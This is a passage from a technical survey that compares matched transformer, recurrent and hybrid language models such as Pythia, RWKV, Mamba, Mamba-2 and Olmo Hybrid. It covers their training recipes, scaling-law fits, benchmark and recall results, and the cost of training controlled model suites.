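| Mamba (2023) | recurrent | 130M, 370M, 790M, 1.4B, 2.8B | 300B | 2,048 |
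| Mamba-2 (2024) | recurrent | 130M, 370M, 780M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 300B | 2,048 |
| Transformer++ (2024) | transformer | 2.7B | 300B | 2,048 |
| Mamba-2 with attention (2024) | hybrid | 2.7B | 300B | 2,048 |
| RWKV-6 (2024) | recurrent | 170M | 330B | not reported |

According to a copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia*, EleutherAI added the two smallest Pythia models later, in November 2023, because researchers had asked for them. At first, it added only the versions trained on the full Pile.

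All three families can be compared up to about 3 billion parameters, the size of the largest Mamba model. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024), which used the models to predict human reading times and brain responses, gives exact parameter counts. In the largest matched trio, RWKV-4 has 2.98 billion parameters, Pythia has 2.78 billion and Mamba has 2.77 billion. Without the embedding and output matrices, the counts are about 2.73, 2.52 and 2.64 billion. RWKV-4 has no model near 1 billion parameters, so only Pythia and the two Mamba versions can be compared at that size.

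Pythia and RWKV-4 can be compared at larger sizes. The largest closely matched pair is Pythia-6.9B and RWKV-4 7B, which has 7.4 billion parameters. The next RWKV-4 model, at 14B, is about a fifth larger than Pythia-12B.

The Mamba releases contain much less than Pythia's. Hugging Face's *mamba-790m* repository has a single file of weights and no earlier versions. Researchers can follow Pythia through 154 stages of training, but they have no matching series of Mamba checkpoints. Pythia, Mamba-790M and the largest Mamba-2 (Hugging Face's *mamba2-2.7b*) all carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

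### How closely RWKV-4 matches Pythia

Michaelov and colleagues write that a shared dataset and comparable sizes let them measure the effect of architecture. Differences between the training runs, including the amount of text, make this less certain. Gu and Dao list RWKV-4 among the models trained on 300 billion tokens, but the RWKV-4 paper gives 330 billion, which is one full pass through the Pile. The standard Pythia models were trained for only about 90% of a pass, so RWKV-4 was trained on some documents that they were not.

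The extra 10% of text probably matters little by itself. With the exponent Merrill and colleagues fitted for Olmo-style models, it would cut the part of the loss due to limited data by about 2%.

Because the token counts differ, Peng and colleagues describe their comparison as "FLOP-matched". We can check this with their figures for computation per token. At the smallest size, RWKV-4 used 2.59 × 10²⁰ operations in training and Pythia-160M used 2.57 × 10²⁰, counting its layers, output matrix and attention arithmetic, a difference of less than 1%. The gap grows with model size. RWKV-4 used about 10% more computation than Pythia at 1.5 billion parameters, 12% more at 3 billion, 14% at 7 billion and 28% at the largest size.

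The small Pythia and RWKV-4 models match in training compute by coincidence. RWKV-4 trains on more tokens, but it does not compare queries with keys, a step that takes up a large share of Pythia's arithmetic at that size, so the two differences offset each other. In larger models, skipping that step saves only a few per cent, while the additional tokens increase compute by the same proportion as before. The largest RWKV-4 model also has more parameters than the largest Pythia model.

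The table of operations in the RWKV-4 paper is a better source for repeating this check than the formula printed below it. The formula wrongly includes the embedding matrix, which the table leaves out, and gives 30% more operations than the table for the smallest model.

Context length is a more serious mismatch. RWKV-4 was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, half the length of Pythia's, so if it fails to recall something from further back, the cause may be its training rather than its fixed-size state. Recall tests on these two families are easier to interpret when the whole prompt fits within 1,024 tokens.

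The training recipes differ as well. RWKV-4 did not use weight decay, a common method of pulling parameters towards zero. Its learning rate stayed constant at first and then fell exponentially. Its loss included an extra term to keep the output layer's scores from drifting, and its embedding matrix started from unusually small values. RWKV-4 was trained in the bfloat16 number format, while Pythia used float16 for every size except 1B, which EleutherAI switched to bfloat16 after float16 caused a loss spike that it could not fix.

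### How closely Mamba matches Pythia

Mamba uses the same corpus, tokenizer, token budget and context length as Pythia, so it passes most of the checks that RWKV-4 fails. Mamba and Pythia differ mainly in their training recipes.

Like Biderman and colleagues, Gu and Dao started from the settings published for GPT-3, but they added an "improved recipe" based on newer models such as PaLM and Llama. They raised the peak learning rate to five times the GPT-3 value, which gave 0.003 for Mamba-130M. Pythia stayed close to the GPT-3 value, with a peak of 0.0006 for Pythia-160M. Gu and Dao also replaced the usual layer normalisation with the simpler RMSNorm and removed the biases (constant terms) from the linear layers.

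The batch sizes also differ. Pythia used batches of 2 million tokens and the smaller Mamba models used half a million, so the Mamba models received about four times as many parameter updates over the same 300 billion tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba used batches of 1 million tokens and received about twice as many updates as Pythia.

An experiment in the Mamba paper suggests that these choices matter. Gu and Dao trained Hyena, another architecture without attention, once with the GPT-3 recipe and once with the improved one. They describe the gain from the improved recipe as large. This is consistent with EleutherAI's finding that retraining Pythia with corrected settings left its benchmark scores unchanged, because those corrections were much smaller than a fivefold rise in the peak learning rate.

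Mamba and Pythia also differ outside the sequence mixer. Half of a transformer's sublayers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Mamba has no separate MLP layers. It stacks identical blocks that each combine information across positions and process individual positions. A gap between Mamba and Pythia could therefore come from the recurrent update, the missing MLPs, the training recipe or a combination of them.

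### Loss and benchmark results

*Transformers are SSMs* reports results for all the families on the same tests. In the table below, the first number in each cell is perplexity on held-out text from the Pile (lower is better). The second is average accuracy on seven tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and school science.

| Size | Pythia | RWKV-4 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
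| 130–160M | 29.64 / 39.0 | – | 10.56 / 42.4 | 10.48 / 42.6 |
| 370–410M | 9.95 / 45.6 | – | 8.28 / 48.7 | 8.21 / 49.0 |
| 780M–1B | 7.82 / 49.0 | – | 7.33 / 53.0 | 7.26 / 53.5 |
| 1.3–1.5B | 7.51 / 51.7 | 7.70 / 51.4 | 6.80 / 56.4 | 6.66 / 56.4 |
| 2.7–3B | 6.73 / 55.7 | 7.00 / 56.4 | 6.22 / 59.9 | 6.09 / 60.2 |
| 6.9–7.4B | 6.51 / 58.3 | 6.31 / 59.3 | – | – |

Mamba outperforms Pythia and RWKV-4 at every size they have in common. The Mamba paper reports the same perplexities and an average over six of the seven tasks, on which Mamba-2.8B scores 63.3, Pythia-2.8B 59.1 and Pythia-6.9B 61.7. Gu and Dao base their claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its size on this result.

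Two of the Pythia-160M results look out of line with the rest of the family. The model's perplexity of 29.64 is about three times that of the next size up, while Mamba's falls only from 10.56 to 8.28 over the same step. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the Mamba paper gives Pythia-160M an accuracy of 33.0, while *Eagle and Finch* gives its Pythia model of that size 38.8. The two papers agree on Mamba-130M to within 0.1, so testing software probably doesn't explain the difference. They may have tested different versions of the model, since EleutherAI replaced the whole suite in April 2023 and each size also has a deduplicated twin. Whatever the cause, the perplexity gap between Pythia and Mamba at this size is a poor estimate of how much attention helps or hurts performance.

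Pythia-6.9B also improves on the smaller Pythia models by less than we would expect. Perplexity falls from 7.51 to 6.73 between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, then only to 6.51 at 6.9 billion parameters. RWKV-4 shows no such slowdown. Its perplexity is worse than Pythia's at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but better at 7 billion. This reversal may be due partly to a weak Pythia-6.9B and partly to the additional computation that RWKV-4 used. A weak Pythia-6.9B would also be easier for a smaller Mamba model to match.

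Average accuracy is not very informative at the smallest sizes. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%, and Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M both score 51.9. On the harder half of ARC, a set of science questions where guessing gives about 25%, they score 24.1 and 24.2. Neither model can do these tasks, so including them in the average hides most of any difference between the models. LAMBADA separates the two much better, with 33.0 for Pythia-160M and 44.3 for Mamba-130M, although Pythia's score there is the one in doubt.

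The RWKV-6 run on the Pile has the same weakness. In *Eagle and Finch*, Peng and colleagues tested four small models on twelve tasks. The average scores were 47.7 for RWKV-4, 47.9 for Pythia, 50.1 for Mamba and 50.7 for RWKV-6. The 3-point gain from RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 is the most informative result, because the two models are versions of one architecture trained with the same corpus, tokenizer and budget. Most of the gain comes from a few tasks, including LAMBADA, where accuracy rose from 33.1 to 44.5.

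RWKV-6's lead of 0.6 over Mamba is much less reliable. Two of the twelve tasks, SciQ and COPA, account for two thirds of it. RWKV-6 also has about 30% more parameters than Mamba-130M, though nearly all of the difference is a second vocabulary matrix. With only one run of each model, chance could easily have reversed their order.

### A stronger transformer on the same data

If Pythia's older recipe explains part of its deficit, a transformer trained with Mamba's recipe should do better. Gu and Dao trained such a baseline, called Transformer++, which has a gated MLP and, like Pythia, rotary position encoding. In 2023 they trained it only at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters and on at most 26 billion tokens, to compare how the architectures scale. They write in the paper's introduction that Mamba outperforms strong modern transformer recipes, but in the section on this experiment they claim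 only that it matches Transformer++ at equal size, which is a much weaker result than the one against Pythia.

A year later, *Transformers are SSMs* reported the full-length comparison, using five models of about 2.7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile with the same hyperparameters and data order.

| Model | Layers | Perplexity on the Pile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
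| Transformer++ | 32 attention, 32 MLP | 6.13 | 60.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 64 recurrent | 6.09 | 60.2 |
| Mamba-2 with MLPs | 32 recurrent, 32 MLP | 6.13 | 59.6 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 58 recurrent, 6 attention | 5.95 | 61.0 |
| Mamba-2 with both | 28 recurrent, 4 attention, 32 MLP | 6.00 | 60.7 |

Replacing Pythia with a more modern transformer, Transformer++, removes more than nine tenths of the loss gap to Mamba-2 and all of the gap in average accuracy. Converted from perplexity, the losses are 1.907 for Pythia-2.8B, 1.813 for Transformer++ and 1.807 for Mamba-2. Transformer++ also does slightly better than the original Mamba-2.8B, which has a perplexity of 6.22 and an average accuracy of 59.9. It beats Pythia-6.9B on both measures, so the claim about matching transformers twice the size also holds for Transformer++.

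Transformer++ improves on Pythia without replacing attention. It combines a different learning rate with a gated MLP, smaller batches and other changes, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from each.

The model in the third row of the table best isolates the effect of the sequence mixer, because it keeps the transformer's alternating layout and replaces each attention layer with a recurrent one. Its perplexity matches that of Transformer++ to two decimal places, and its average accuracy is 0.6 points lower. The hybrid with six attention layers is the best of the five models on both measures, which fits the theory that a few attention layers are enough to supply the recall that a fixed-size state lacks.

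These differences are small, and each model comes from a single run. The later PolyPythias repeat Pythia's smaller sizes with different seeds, but these five models have no such repeats. The shared hyperparameters may also suit one architecture better than another. On small models of DNA sequences, Gu and Dao found that Mamba's best learning rate was the highest they tried, four times the best rate for Transformer++.

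Three of the five models are public. The State Space Models account on Hugging Face uploaded the transformer as *transformerpp-2.7b* (2024) in June 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also hosts Mamba-2 and the hybrid with six attention layers. Documentation on GitHub confirms the corpus and token budget for all three. The account has no other Transformer++ models, so the smaller baselines from the 2023 paper are missing, as are the two models that combine Mamba-2 with MLPs.

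For most questions about finished models, this trio is a better choice than Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The three models match in data, data order, recipe and size, and the transformer and the recurrent model also have almost equal loss. If they differ in recall or in how they respond to an interpretability method, the cause is probably not a difference in general quality. Researchers who need several sizes or a record of training still have to use Pythia, although its match is weaker.

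A smaller set on Hugging Face is similarly matched at about 1 billion parameters. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, trained a Llama-style transformer, a Mamba model and a model called Based, which combines convolutions, local attention and a simplified form of attention that can run as a recurrence. All three were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. Pythia was trained on 30 times as many tokens, so this set is useful mainly for checking whether a result from the larger trio also appears in other models. The group later trained a Mamba and a Based model on 50 billion tokens, but that pair has no pure transformer.

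### What limits these families now

All of these models are weak by current standards. They were trained on around 300 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid used. The best recurrent model in the three-way range, Mamba-2-2.7B, answers 36.4% of the harder ARC questions correctly, not far above guessing. The models are of little use for methods that need a model to reason through a problem or carry out a plan, and are better suited to studying simple abilities, such as copying, recalling facts and applying grammar.

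These families also consist almost entirely of base models. EleutherAI and the makers of Mamba released no versions trained to follow instructions. The RWKV project produced one, Raven, by fine-tuning RWKV-4, but no Pythia or Mamba model has the same post-training. To compare how the architectures refuse requests or respond to safety training, researchers have to do the post-training themselves, with the same data for each model.

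The Pile also limits what these models can be tested on, because its text is almost all English and ends in 2020. The models know nothing about later events, and their scores in another language would mostly reflect how little of that language they were trained on.

The corpus has also become harder to use. One of its components, Books3, consists of pirated books, and the site that hosted it took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The models' Apache licence covers their weights but does not settle the rights to the training text. Training a new recurrent model on Pythia's exact batches requires the tokenised copies of the Pile, which Pythia's documentation still pointed to in March 2024. Before planning such a run, researchers may want to check that the files are still available and that their institution permits using them.

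## Small suites trained side by side

A team that trains every architecture itself can avoid most of the accidental differences between Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. It must decide which text to train the models on, how large to make each network, which settings to use for each run and when to save checkpoints. Three recent projects made these choices differently, at very different costs.

The smallest suite is Parc, short for "parallel architecture". Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained the 160M Pythia, 130M Mamba and 169M RWKV-4 designs from scratch on OpenWebText, six times each. They wanted to know whether different architectures go through the same stages during training.

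Ai2's suite accompanies Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid at seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, mainly to fit scaling laws. They also trained 11 variants at the same sizes, including models with Mamba-2 layers and hybrids with more or less attention.

The largest project, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), trained 64 models at Meta with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, each on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. It compares Llama-style transformers with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention (GLA). A GLA layer lets stored associations fade and adds new ones, but unlike Gated DeltaNet, it doesn't remove the old value first. Half of the models also have Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

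### Fixing the text and its order

All Parc models use Pythia's tokenizer. The Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models use the same six seeds. Models with the same seed train on the same sequences at the same steps, so data order cannot explain a difference between architectures. Models with different seeds differ in both initial weights and data order, so comparing them does not separate the two effects.

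Each training step uses 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, which makes 2.1 billion tokens per run over 4,000 steps. The paper's appendix gives "a total of 0.5M tokens", but this is the amount per step. A full Parc run uses as many tokens as the first 1,000 steps of a Pythia run, which is less than 1% of Pythia's training. Parc has 73 checkpoints over this period, compared with Pythia's 12.

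Allen-Zhu also gave the architectures the same text in the same order, but divided it differently. The transformers trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The recurrent models used sequences of 16,384 tokens at the smallest size, 12,288 at the middle size and 4,096 at the largest. Their batches were also smaller, so they made two to three times as many updates over the same text. Researchers can therefore compare the models after equal numbers of tokens, but not updates. According to Allen-Zhu, the differences favour the recurrent models, which makes any transformer win more convincing.

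### Setting the size and shape of each network

Parc keeps the published shape of each design. Merrill and colleagues instead matched width, depth and number of heads, so their models' parameter counts differ by an amount that changes with size.

| Nominal size | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure Gated DeltaNet | One attention mixer | One Gated DeltaNet mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 57M | 73M | 78M | 4d² | 21d² |
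| 370M | 371M | 523M | 574M | 4d² | 16d² |
| 1B | 1,279M | 1,482M | 1,549M | 4d² | 8d² |

The last two columns give the approximate number of parameters in one sequence mixer, where d is the model's width. They follow from the formulas in the Olmo Hybrid report. The Gated DeltaNet mixer is so large in small models because Ai2 rounded the size of each head up to a multiple of 128. In a 370M model, this increases the head size from 48 to 128. In the 7B Olmo Hybrid, which doesn't round this way, the mixer has about 6d² parameters.

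The hybrid's design therefore changes with its size. The scaling law uses each model's exact parameter count but has no term for the recurrent layers shrinking relative to the rest of the network. Extending the law to 7 billion parameters or more assumes that this shrinkage makes little difference.

Allen-Zhu matched the three recurrent designs much more strictly, giving each a state of 256d numbers per block, the same number of heads and the same split of parameters between the recurrent layer and the MLP. With the default settings of a widely used software library, the state in each block would hold 256d numbers in GLA, 384d in Gated DeltaNet and 512d in Mamba-2, so a difference in recall could come simply from the size of the state.

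This stricter match required changes to the designs. Mamba-2 normally has no MLPs and twice as many layers, so Allen-Zhu replaced every second Mamba-2 layer with an MLP. In GLA and Gated DeltaNet, Allen-Zhu replaced a gate that took up a third of the recurrent layer's parameters with a much smaller one, and used the freed parameters to enlarge the rest of the layer. The paper calls these versions GLA5 and GDN2. Results from this suite may not hold for the standard versions that other developers use.

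The transformers match the recurrent models less closely than the recurrent models match each other. At 8 billion parameters, attention has about 2.5d² parameters per block and the recurrent layers have 6d², and the MLPs make up the difference.

### Choosing learning rates and repeats

Parc follows each architecture's original training settings where possible. Each design therefore gets settings its developers chose, but some of the differences in training recipe between the original families remain. Merrill and colleagues used the same optimiser settings and batch-size rule throughout. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained each model at the best two or three.

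Only Parc repeats its runs with different seeds. If two architectures were equally good at something, one of them would still do better in all six seed-matched pairs about once in 32 times by chance. With two pairs, this would happen half the time. Merrill and colleagues made one run for each combination of size and architecture. Allen-Zhu used a single seed because one 8B run costs roughly $100,000, and argues that a second learning rate also shows whether a conclusion holds in another run.

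Training at several learning rates guards against a badly tuned baseline, but it doesn't measure how much results vary by chance. The summary tables take the best score on each benchmark from any learning rate, so one row can combine several runs. The smaller recurrent models also had three runs to draw from, while the transformers had two. The paper reports every run separately as well, and those scores are safer for close comparisons.

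Repeating runs with different seeds matters even more when the runs are short. In an earlier study that Allen-Zhu cites, models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens. Once well tuned, most architectures scored about the same on standard benchmarks, and the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. A suite of that size needs either several seeds or more sensitive tests.

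### Deciding when to save and measure

Parc has 73 checkpoints for each of 18 runs, or 1,314 in all. Michaelov and colleagues believe these are the first public Mamba and RWKV models with a series of checkpoints. They analysed only ten checkpoints per run, so other researchers can use the rest to look more closely at when a change occurs. At four bytes per parameter, the full set is about 0.8 terabytes.

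Merrill and colleagues measured the loss at five token budgets, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, within each training run. They held the learning rate constant until the run approached a budget, then lowered it to zero, measured the loss, and raised the rate again to continue. Training a separate model for each budget would have taken nearly twice as much computation. Seven runs gave them 35 measurements per architecture.

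The five measurements from one run are not independent, since they share the same initial weights and much of the same text. Merrill and colleagues resampled the 35 points as if they were independent when estimating the uncertainty of their scaling laws, so their intervals are probably too narrow. The intervals also leave out most of the variation between seeds.

### How many tokens a hybrid saves

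In one of two fits of the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, Merrill and colleagues let all five constants vary, and none clearly differed between the transformer and the hybrid. The estimate of B, the data coefficient, was 83 for the transformer (95% interval 30 to 495) and 82 for the hybrid (95% interval 37 to 220).

Merrill and colleagues then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture, which narrowed the intervals. B was 94.9 for the transformer (interval 88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1). These intervals do not overlap, and they treat the hybrid's lower B as their most robust finding. An appendix table gives slightly different values that support the same conclusion. The pure Gated DeltaNet model had a B of 90.8, and its interval overlaps with the transformer's.

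If everything else were equal, the hybrid would need (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.57 times as many tokens as the transformer to reach the same loss, a saving of 43%. But in this fit the hybrid also has a slightly higher E, 1.597 against 1.569. With more text, this disadvantage stays the same while the benefit of a lower B shrinks. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these losses:

| Model size and text | Transformer | Hybrid |
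|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters, 20B tokens | 2.835 | 2.784 |
| 7B parameters, 6T tokens | 2.206 | 2.205 |

In the first row, the hybrid would reach the transformer's loss after about 12.4 billion tokens, 38% fewer than the transformer. In the second row, it would need almost as many tokens as the transformer. However, the real 7B models ended at different losses, 2.17 for Olmo 3 after 5.9 trillion tokens and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid after 5.5 trillion. The fit with free exponents predicted both losses to within 0.3%.

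The fit that gives a clear difference in B thus predicts no gap between the large models. Another fit does predict the gap, but the gap cannot be attributed to any one constant. The estimates of E are also uncertain, with overlapping intervals. If E is the same for both architectures, the hybrid's savings would persist at larger sizes. A lower B alone is not enough to plan a training budget.

Merrill and colleagues used the free fit for their main projection, in which the transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. Of the six sizes they list, only 3 billion has an interval that rules out equal token needs. The evidence is stronger for small training budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, where the hybrid's fitted loss is 0.07 to 0.11 lower than the transformer's and the intervals for the difference exclude zero.

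### Choosing tests that can show a difference

Ai2's small models differed in loss, but those differences may not appear in the average benchmark scores that papers often report. Allen-Zhu's suite shows how much the choice of test can matter, even for much larger models.

On standard benchmarks, the 8B recurrent models without Canon layers look as good as the matching transformer or slightly better. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the transformer scores 66.9, Mamba-2 67.3, GLA5 67.6 and GDN2 68.0. Allen-Zhu then tested recall with a prompt that states the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asks for one of the years.

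| Unrelated text | Transformers, 8B | Recurrent models, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |

The gap is larger in smaller models. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the weakest recurrent model at 1.3 billion parameters answers 72.5% of the questions correctly. All of these prompts are well within the length the models trained on, and the recurrent state has far more space than five names and years need. Allen-Zhu concludes that the recurrent models learn this skill more slowly, but does not rule out that longer training or better data would close the gap.

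A more common recall test does not reveal the problem. It hides an artificial sentence containing a "magic number" in other text, and every model scores at least 99.4% at 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu explains that such a sentence stands out, so a recurrent model can detect and store it. A test can also fail to distinguish architectures because it is too hard. Nearly all the models did no better than guessing when the answer required linking two statements.

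Comparing models without Canon layers can also overstate the benefit of the delta rule. Without these layers, GDN2 beats GLA5 on the benchmark average at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With them, the two are within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu infers that on these benchmarks, the delta rule mostly helps the model combine neighbouring tokens, which a Canon layer does with very few parameters.

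Comparisons between transformers and recurrent models have a similar problem, because Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers usually include a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrent update, and ordinary transformers have none. Adding Canon layers to the transformers and changing how they encode position raised their benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Ai2's hybrids have short convolutions but its transformers do not, which may explain some of the hybrids' lower loss. A builder can test this by adding a transformer with short convolutions to the suite.

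### What a suite costs

One Parc run takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for Pythia and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for Mamba and RWKV, counted the same way as for the original Pythia and Mamba models. Pythia uses only about 3% more computation than Mamba, a smaller gap than between the original models, because the shorter sequences reduce the computation needed for attention. All 18 runs together used about a ninth of the computation used to train the original Pythia-160M.

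Allen-Zhu reports that training 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5,200 hours on one H200 GPU. This works out to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the quoted price of an 8B run implies about $2.50 per GPU-hour. We can use these rates to roughly estimate the cost of the other suites.

| Training | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 Parc models | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | $65 |
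| The three Parc designs, once each, on 300B tokens | 7 × 10²⁰ | 600 | $1,500 |
| Ai2's transformer at all seven sizes | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2,300 | $6,000 |
| One 1.3B model on 1T tokens | 8 × 10²¹ | 7,000 | $18,000 |
| One 8B model on 1T tokens | 5 × 10²² | 40,000 | $100,000 |
| All 64 models from Allen-Zhu | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | $3 million |

The figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because small models tend to use a GPU less efficiently. The table also leaves out failed runs and tuning, which can take nearly as much compute as the final models. Allen-Zhu used about another million GPU-hours to develop the matching rules and the modified recurrent designs.

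Even if the estimate in the second row is several times too low, a university group could probably afford the training. Training the Parc designs for as long as Pythia was trained would produce a transformer and two recurrent models with the same data order and a full series of checkpoints, which the Pile families lack. Most groups can't afford to train several architectures at 8 billion parameters.

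### Which models other researchers can use

Michaelov and colleagues released all of Parc's weights and its training code. Researchers can run any test or interpretability method on the models, though they were trained on so little text that they have few abilities to study.

The front page of the Olmo Hybrid report links to the training code and to the weights and logs for the 7B models, but not to weights for the smaller models. Anyone planning a study around those weights would need to ask Ai2 about them first. The published losses and parameter counts are enough to check much of the scaling analysis.

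Allen-Zhu released the weights of the 16 transformers, which were the only ones cleared for release. For the 48 recurrent models, the public files contain the training recipes, scores and training curves. Other researchers can reanalyse these results, but they cannot run new tests on the recurrent models, examine their internal activity, or steer or post-train them. They also can't find out whether the recurrent models fail at recall because they never store the birth year or because they cannot read it back. Researchers can use the public weights to compare transformers with and without Canon layers. To compare them with a recurrent model, they would have to retrain one, which costs about $18,000 for the smallest size.

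| Suite | Architectures | Sizes | Tokens per run | Seeds | Checkpoints per run | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parc | transformer, Mamba, RWKV-4 | 130–169M | 2.1B | 6 | 73 | yes |
| Ai2's small models | transformer, Gated DeltaNet, hybrid, 11 variants | 60M–1B, seven sizes | up to 160 per parameter | 1 | 5 measured | none linked in the report |
| Allen-Zhu, transformers | Llama design, with and without Canon layers | 1.3B, 3B, 8B | 1T, also 2T at 1.3B | 1, at two learning rates | 1 released | yes |
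| Allen-Zhu, recurrent models | Mamba-2, GLA5, GDN2, with and without Canon layers | 1.3B, 3B, 8B | 1T | 1, at two or three learning rates | none released | no |

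## Matched pairs at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and where matching stops

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, was the first matched comparison at this scale. It compared a transformer, two purely recurrent models and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Earlier controlled comparisons used models below 3 billion parameters or very short training runs. For example, Jamba's developers compared 7-billion-parameter models, including a hybrid, on only 50 billion tokens.

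Ai2 added a second comparison in March 2026, when it released Olmo Hybrid as a counterpart to its transformer Olmo 3. Ai2 published both models, whereas NVIDIA published only some of its models. However, Ai2 trained the hybrid later than Olmo 3 and with a slightly different recipe, while NVIDIA trained its models with identical settings.

### How NVIDIA matched its models

All four NVIDIA models have a width of 4,096, a context length of 4,096 tokens and the same vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. With a vocabulary that large, the embedding and output matrices hold about 2.1 billion parameters, a quarter of each model.

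| Model | Sequence mixers | MLP layers | Parameters | Without embedding and output matrices | Token budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 32 attention | 32 | 8.53B | 6.4B | 1.1T, 3.5T |
| Mamba | 56 recurrent | none | 8.15B | 6.1B | 1.1T |
| Mamba-2 | 56 recurrent | none | 8.24B | 6.1B | 1.1T, 3.5T |
| Mamba-2-Hybrid | 24 recurrent, 4 attention | 28 | 8.66B | 6.6B | 1.1T, 3.5T |

Waleffe and colleagues describe the hybrid as 7% attention, but they count its MLPs as layers. Attention makes up 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens, or 14%, compared with 25% in Olmo Hybrid.

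Within each token budget, every architecture had the same data, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Waleffe and colleagues chose a shared recipe because their smaller experiments suggested that Mamba and transformers need similar settings. They left Mamba out of the longer run because it trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2.

The 3.5-trillion-token training runs used a different dataset from the 1.1-trillion-token runs, with batches four times as large and triple the peak learning rate. Because of the larger batches, the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens received fewer updates (about 0.83 million) than those trained on 1.1 trillion (about 1.05 million). Comparisons between architectures at one budget are well controlled, but a change in results between budgets could come from any of these differences as well as from the additional text.

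### Multiple-choice questions and examples in the prompt

The table below gives average accuracy on five tasks about everyday situations and school science, and accuracy on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. A prompt can contain the question alone or begin with five solved examples. Learning from such examples without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

| Tokens | Model | Five tasks | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
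|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | Transformer | 67.9 | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| 1.1T | Mamba | 68.1 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| 1.1T | Mamba-2 | 68.6 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| 3.5T | Transformer | 68.1 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| 3.5T | Mamba-2 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| 3.5T | Mamba-2-Hybrid | 70.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent models match the transformer on the five tasks but do little better than guessing on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. To find out why, Waleffe and colleagues changed the question format. In the standard format, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the full answers. Without examples, the transformer scores 37.3%, Mamba 38.3% and Mamba-2 37.7% in the cloze format.

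The recurrent models therefore contain about as much knowledge as the transformer but have trouble with the lettered format. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that they cannot easily move information about each answer into a single letter, which attention does well. A recurrent model's low score on lettered questions may thus reflect the format more than its knowledge of the subject.

After 3.5 trillion tokens, most of the problem is gone. Without examples, Mamba-2 scores slightly higher than the transformer, and with examples it scores slightly lower. The transformer still gains the most from five examples, 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the hybrid and 1.5 for Mamba-2. (Waleffe and colleagues attribute the 1.5-point gain to the hybrid in their text, but their scores show that it is Mamba-2's.) With one run per architecture, these differences are only weak evidence that transformers are better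 at in-context learning.

On the five tasks, the longer run improved the transformer by only 0.3 points over its 1.1-trillion-token version, compared with 2.1 points for Mamba-2. Tripling the training text should have helped the transformer more than that. The new learning rate and batch size may have suited it less well, or it may have had an unlucky run. Either would exaggerate the advantage of the other two models.

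### Copying from a phone book

The recurrent models stayed weak at copying for longer. Waleffe and colleagues used the phone-book test that Jelassi and colleagues had applied to much smaller models. The prompt contains a list of names and phone numbers, two example questions with their answers, and a question about a third person.

The transformer gives the right number almost every time for lists up to its full context length of 4,096 tokens. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, Mamba and Mamba-2 start making mistakes at about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 is still unreliable beyond about 1,000 tokens.

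The recurrent models retain some information from the list. Their wrong answers usually share several digits, in the right places, with the correct number, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". They also do better when the prompt names the person before the list, since they can then store only that person's entry. Even so, their accuracy falls before the list reaches 4,096 tokens.

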